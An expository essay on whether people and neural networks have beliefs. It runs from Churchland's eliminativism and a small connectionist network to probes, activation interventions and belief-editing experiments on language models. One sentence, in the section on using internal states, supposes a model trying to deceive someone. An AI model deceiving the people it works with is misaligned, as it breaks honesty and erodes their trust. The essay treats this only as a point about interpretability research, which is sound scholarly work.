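Paul Churchland questioned whether even people have beliefs, which both sides of that argument assume. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires don't exist, and that folk psychology, the everyday theory that explains behaviour in terms of them, is mistaken. Churchland complained that folk psychology has hardly improved in over two thousand years, explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, and doesn't fit with what neuroscience is discovering, a record that would lead scientists to look for another theory if this were physics.

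Stich and Ravenscroft separate four claims in the usual case for eliminativism:

- Words such as "belief" and "desire" are terms of a common-sense theory of the mind.
- That theory is seriously wrong.
- A mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs or desires.
- Beliefs and desires don't exist.

It would be hard to accept that people have no beliefs or desires. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no beliefs or desires, both answers are false. Fodor wrote that the collapse of this way of explaining action would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

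The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that a theory is wrong to the claim that the things it describes don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that planets had never existed. Chemists did conclude this about phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. Ramsey and colleagues say that the difference depends on whether the better theory contains anything similar enough to what the old one described, and admit that this is a matter of judgement. The fourth claim doesn't follow directly from the third either. As *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out, a science may have no place for middle-sized things without implying that there are no tables or chairs.

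Stich and Ravenscroft question the claim that folk psychology is a theory. The term can refer to the ideas implicit in how people talk about minds, or to whatever in people's heads lets them predict one another. If the latter is more like a skill or a recipe, it can't be false even if it works badly, so an argument that depends on folk psychology being a false theory fails.

### A network that learned sixteen sentences

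Ramsey, Stich and Garon gave a more specific argument for eliminativism, based on what a belief would have to be. They say that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the idea that beliefs are separate states that each have a meaning and can each cause behaviour and further beliefs. For example, we find it natural to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

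They then trained a small artificial neural network in which they could find no such states. Such a network consists of units that each hold a number, and connections that each have a weight. A unit calculates its number from the numbers it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and a constant called its bias. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. With every unit connected to all those in the next layer, this makes 68 weights and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers.

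The network was trained to classify sentences as true or false. Ramsey and colleagues coded each sentence as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Ten of the sixteen training sentences were true and six, such as "Fish have legs", were false. Backpropagation, a standard training procedure, adjusted the weights and biases to reduce the error until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

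The network had stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stored only that information. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the connections from the first two input units affect all sixteen answers. No input unit is active for just one of the sentences, and the signals from all the input units pass through the same four hidden units.

Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network, Network B, on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, whereas two conventional databases would differ by one entry. The differences in weights didn't correspond to the extra sentence in any systematic way.

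A critic could use their coding against the example. In Network B, the ninth and tenth input units are active only for "Fish have eggs", so setting their eight connections to zero would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. But those connections belong to the word "eggs" rather than to the belief about fish, since "Dogs have eggs" would use them too. The example therefore still holds, although the new information is less thoroughly mixed with the old than it first appears.

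Suppose Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler is lying. The butler says he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, but Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. We assume that he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues argue that if his memory were a larger version of Network A, there would be no fact about which belief he used, because the same weights would store both.

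They conclude that *if* human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They don't claim that it does. Several replies to them accept the "if" and deny that the conclusion follows:

- *The beliefs may be there in a hidden code.* A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, and yet someone who knows the system can delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues agree that discovering such a code in their networks would seriously undermine the argument, but see no reason to expect one.
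- *A belief may be a pattern of activity in the hidden units.* "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12. However, the pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it.
- *A belief may be a disposition to produce such a pattern.* Dispositions last, but in this network they all depend on the same weights. We still couldn't say that the one about the hotel was at work and the one about the train wasn't.

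Someone with a dispositional account of belief like Schwitzgebel's can also reject the demand for separate states, but must then find another way to explain what it means for Clouseau to have used one belief and not the other. The reply about a hidden code is more interesting to an engineer because she can test it. Researchers who study much larger networks have in effect been looking for that code.

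### Standards for a belief in a language model

A language model is a network that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Some people argue that it can't believe anything because all it does is predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people keep track of some truths because that helps them do so. Keeping track of what is true could also help a model predict text.

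The usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't suit a model. We can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't, and see which bet she takes, but we can't pay a model, and it is unclear that it would care. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a model's behaviour is limited to text. This is less true of models that control robots or use other software. But researchers have more access to a model than to a person, since they can read and alter every number inside the network.

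They often do this with a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the network's internal numbers, but not the text, and learns to recover a property such as whether the text is true. To decide whether the probe has found a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model ought to know the answer, most of the beliefs that the probe reads off are true.
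- **Coherence.** The beliefs fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it disbelieves that Paris is *not* in France, and rephrasing a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a probe's accuracy isn't enough on its own. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones very well, but none of the sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would give, even when the probes had trained on some negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up something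 that correlated with truth in the original set.

Coherence has the same weakness, since true sentences and widely believed sentences can both form consistent sets. An earlier method by Collin Burns and colleagues looked for consistency without using information about which sentences were true. It also proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tried it on negated sentences.

The evidence on uniformity was mildly negative. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in a network's activity that separates true sentences from false ones. The direction sometimes differed even between closely related sets of sentences, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. A model may therefore have several ways of representing truth rather than a single general one.

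I would expect uniformity to be the most disputed of the four standards, but Herrmann and Levinstein are candid about its purpose.

A model could represent truth one way for statements about cities and another way for statements about numbers, and use both representations. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They ask for uniformity across subjects because it would let researchers identify a model's beliefs about questions nobody can yet answer.

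To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether sentences were true, and shifted its internal activity from the "true" end of a direction towards the "false" end, or the reverse. If the answers get systematically worse, the model was probably using that state. The test is harder to interpret outside such simple questions. A model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, so how a belief should affect its output depends on what the model is trying to do.

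### Reading and changing what a network represents

Herrmann and Levinstein deal only with belief. David Chalmers wants to recover a network's goals, probabilities and suppositions too, and calls this programme "propositional interpretability". He thinks finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent killing humans or *not* killing them. Even the complete proposition doesn't settle the network's attitude to it. A network that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, have it as a goal, or be working out what would follow from it.

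Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logging" system, which would take a description of a network and list the network's attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might give the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Since a single belief can imply endlessly many others, he suggests recording only active attitudes or the most important ones. He expects the work to take decades.

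He draws on two principles from philosophy to decide what an internal state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with, so a unit that responds to cats may represent cats. Under the use principle, a state represents what it leads the system to deal with, so if strengthening the unit's activity makes the system seek out cats, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats. Researchers use probes to find correlations, and interventions to add evidence about use.

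The experiments Chalmers discusses, from 2021 to 2024, had some success in finding belief-like states. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) trained probes on a network that had read about a miniature world, and could use them to tell whether, for instance, a key was in a chest. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, and used probes to find out which squares it represented as black, white or empty. When they changed the activity for a square from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece there, so it was using this information.

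Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for a more lasting belief in GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the model's activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activity one layer at a time. Apart from the last layer, restoring certain activity in the middle of the network did the most to bring back "Paris". They then adjusted that part of the network so that the model answered "Rome", and it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

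The edited belief was fragile, however. The model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though a person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would surely make that connection. The changes also tend to depend on the prompt's wording, and the network handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

These results partly answer Ramsey and colleagues. In the Othello experiment, researchers found meaningful states that a network had learned in training, and changing those states affected its next move. But the states were patterns of activity that described the current game. The edit to GPT-J changed weights, which last, but it didn't change everything the belief should affect. Neither result shows a state that is lasting, separate and available wherever it is relevant, as Henry's belief about the car keys is supposed to be.

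Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to what Fodor had in mind. They used one probe to detect names such as "Greg", another to detect countries such as "Italy", and a third to identify which name the network had linked with which country. By combining the probes, they recovered whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. The network seems to link a name with a country by giving their representations matching values in a certain part of its activity. These representations have parts that can recombine, as Fodor's argument from families of thoughts implies they should, although the researchers had chosen the kinds of parts in advance.

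Goals are harder to find with these methods. Chalmers points out that Meng's method does not currently apply to desires or probabilities. He suggests that researchers might extend it with sentences such as "My goal is that …", but a network could complete that sentence without pursuing the goal.

A better test would use the principle that a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a trained network controls the mail robot, and researchers have found the state that represents where the charger is. When the battery is low, they change this state so that it represents the charger as being on the second floor instead of the ground floor. If the robot takes the lift to the second floor, and looks for another way up when the lift is out of order, it is treating the charger as something to reach. A robot that had only learned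 to turn left when its charge was low would still turn left. The test can work only if the researchers are right that the state they changed is the robot's belief about where the charger is.

### What each position would count as success

Suppose someone claims that this robot's network believes that the charger is free. The positions ask for different evidence:

| Position | What would support the claim |
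|---|---|
| Dennett | People can reliably predict what the robot does by assuming that it believes this and is rational. |
| McCarthy | The ascription helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the robot. |
| Jonker and colleagues | The robot has received information that the charger is free, and nothing to the contrary since. |
| Fodor | The network contains a representation with parts for "charger" and "free", which can recombine with others and which helps to cause the trip. |
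| Ramsey and colleagues | The network has a separate, lasting state with this meaning, which is at work in some decisions and not in others. |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | A state that is accurate, coherent and uniform to a high degree marks the sentence as true, and the network uses it. |
| Chalmers | A method for logging the network's attitudes lists this one, ideally with the reasons for it and the mechanism behind it. |

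Churchland would accept that the predictions succeed, but not that they support the claim, since people also made good predictions with Ptolemy's astronomy. He would ask whether the best science of such networks needs anything like a belief.

The same results can therefore support one position but not another. If colleagues predict the robot's trips correctly 95 times out of 100, but a probe that works on the ground floor fails upstairs, the successful predictions are all the evidence Dennett requires. Herrmann and Levinstein would say the robot may be tracking its chargers in a piecemeal way. An eliminativist could cite the failed probe as support, but she would lose that support if someone found a different code that worked on both floors.
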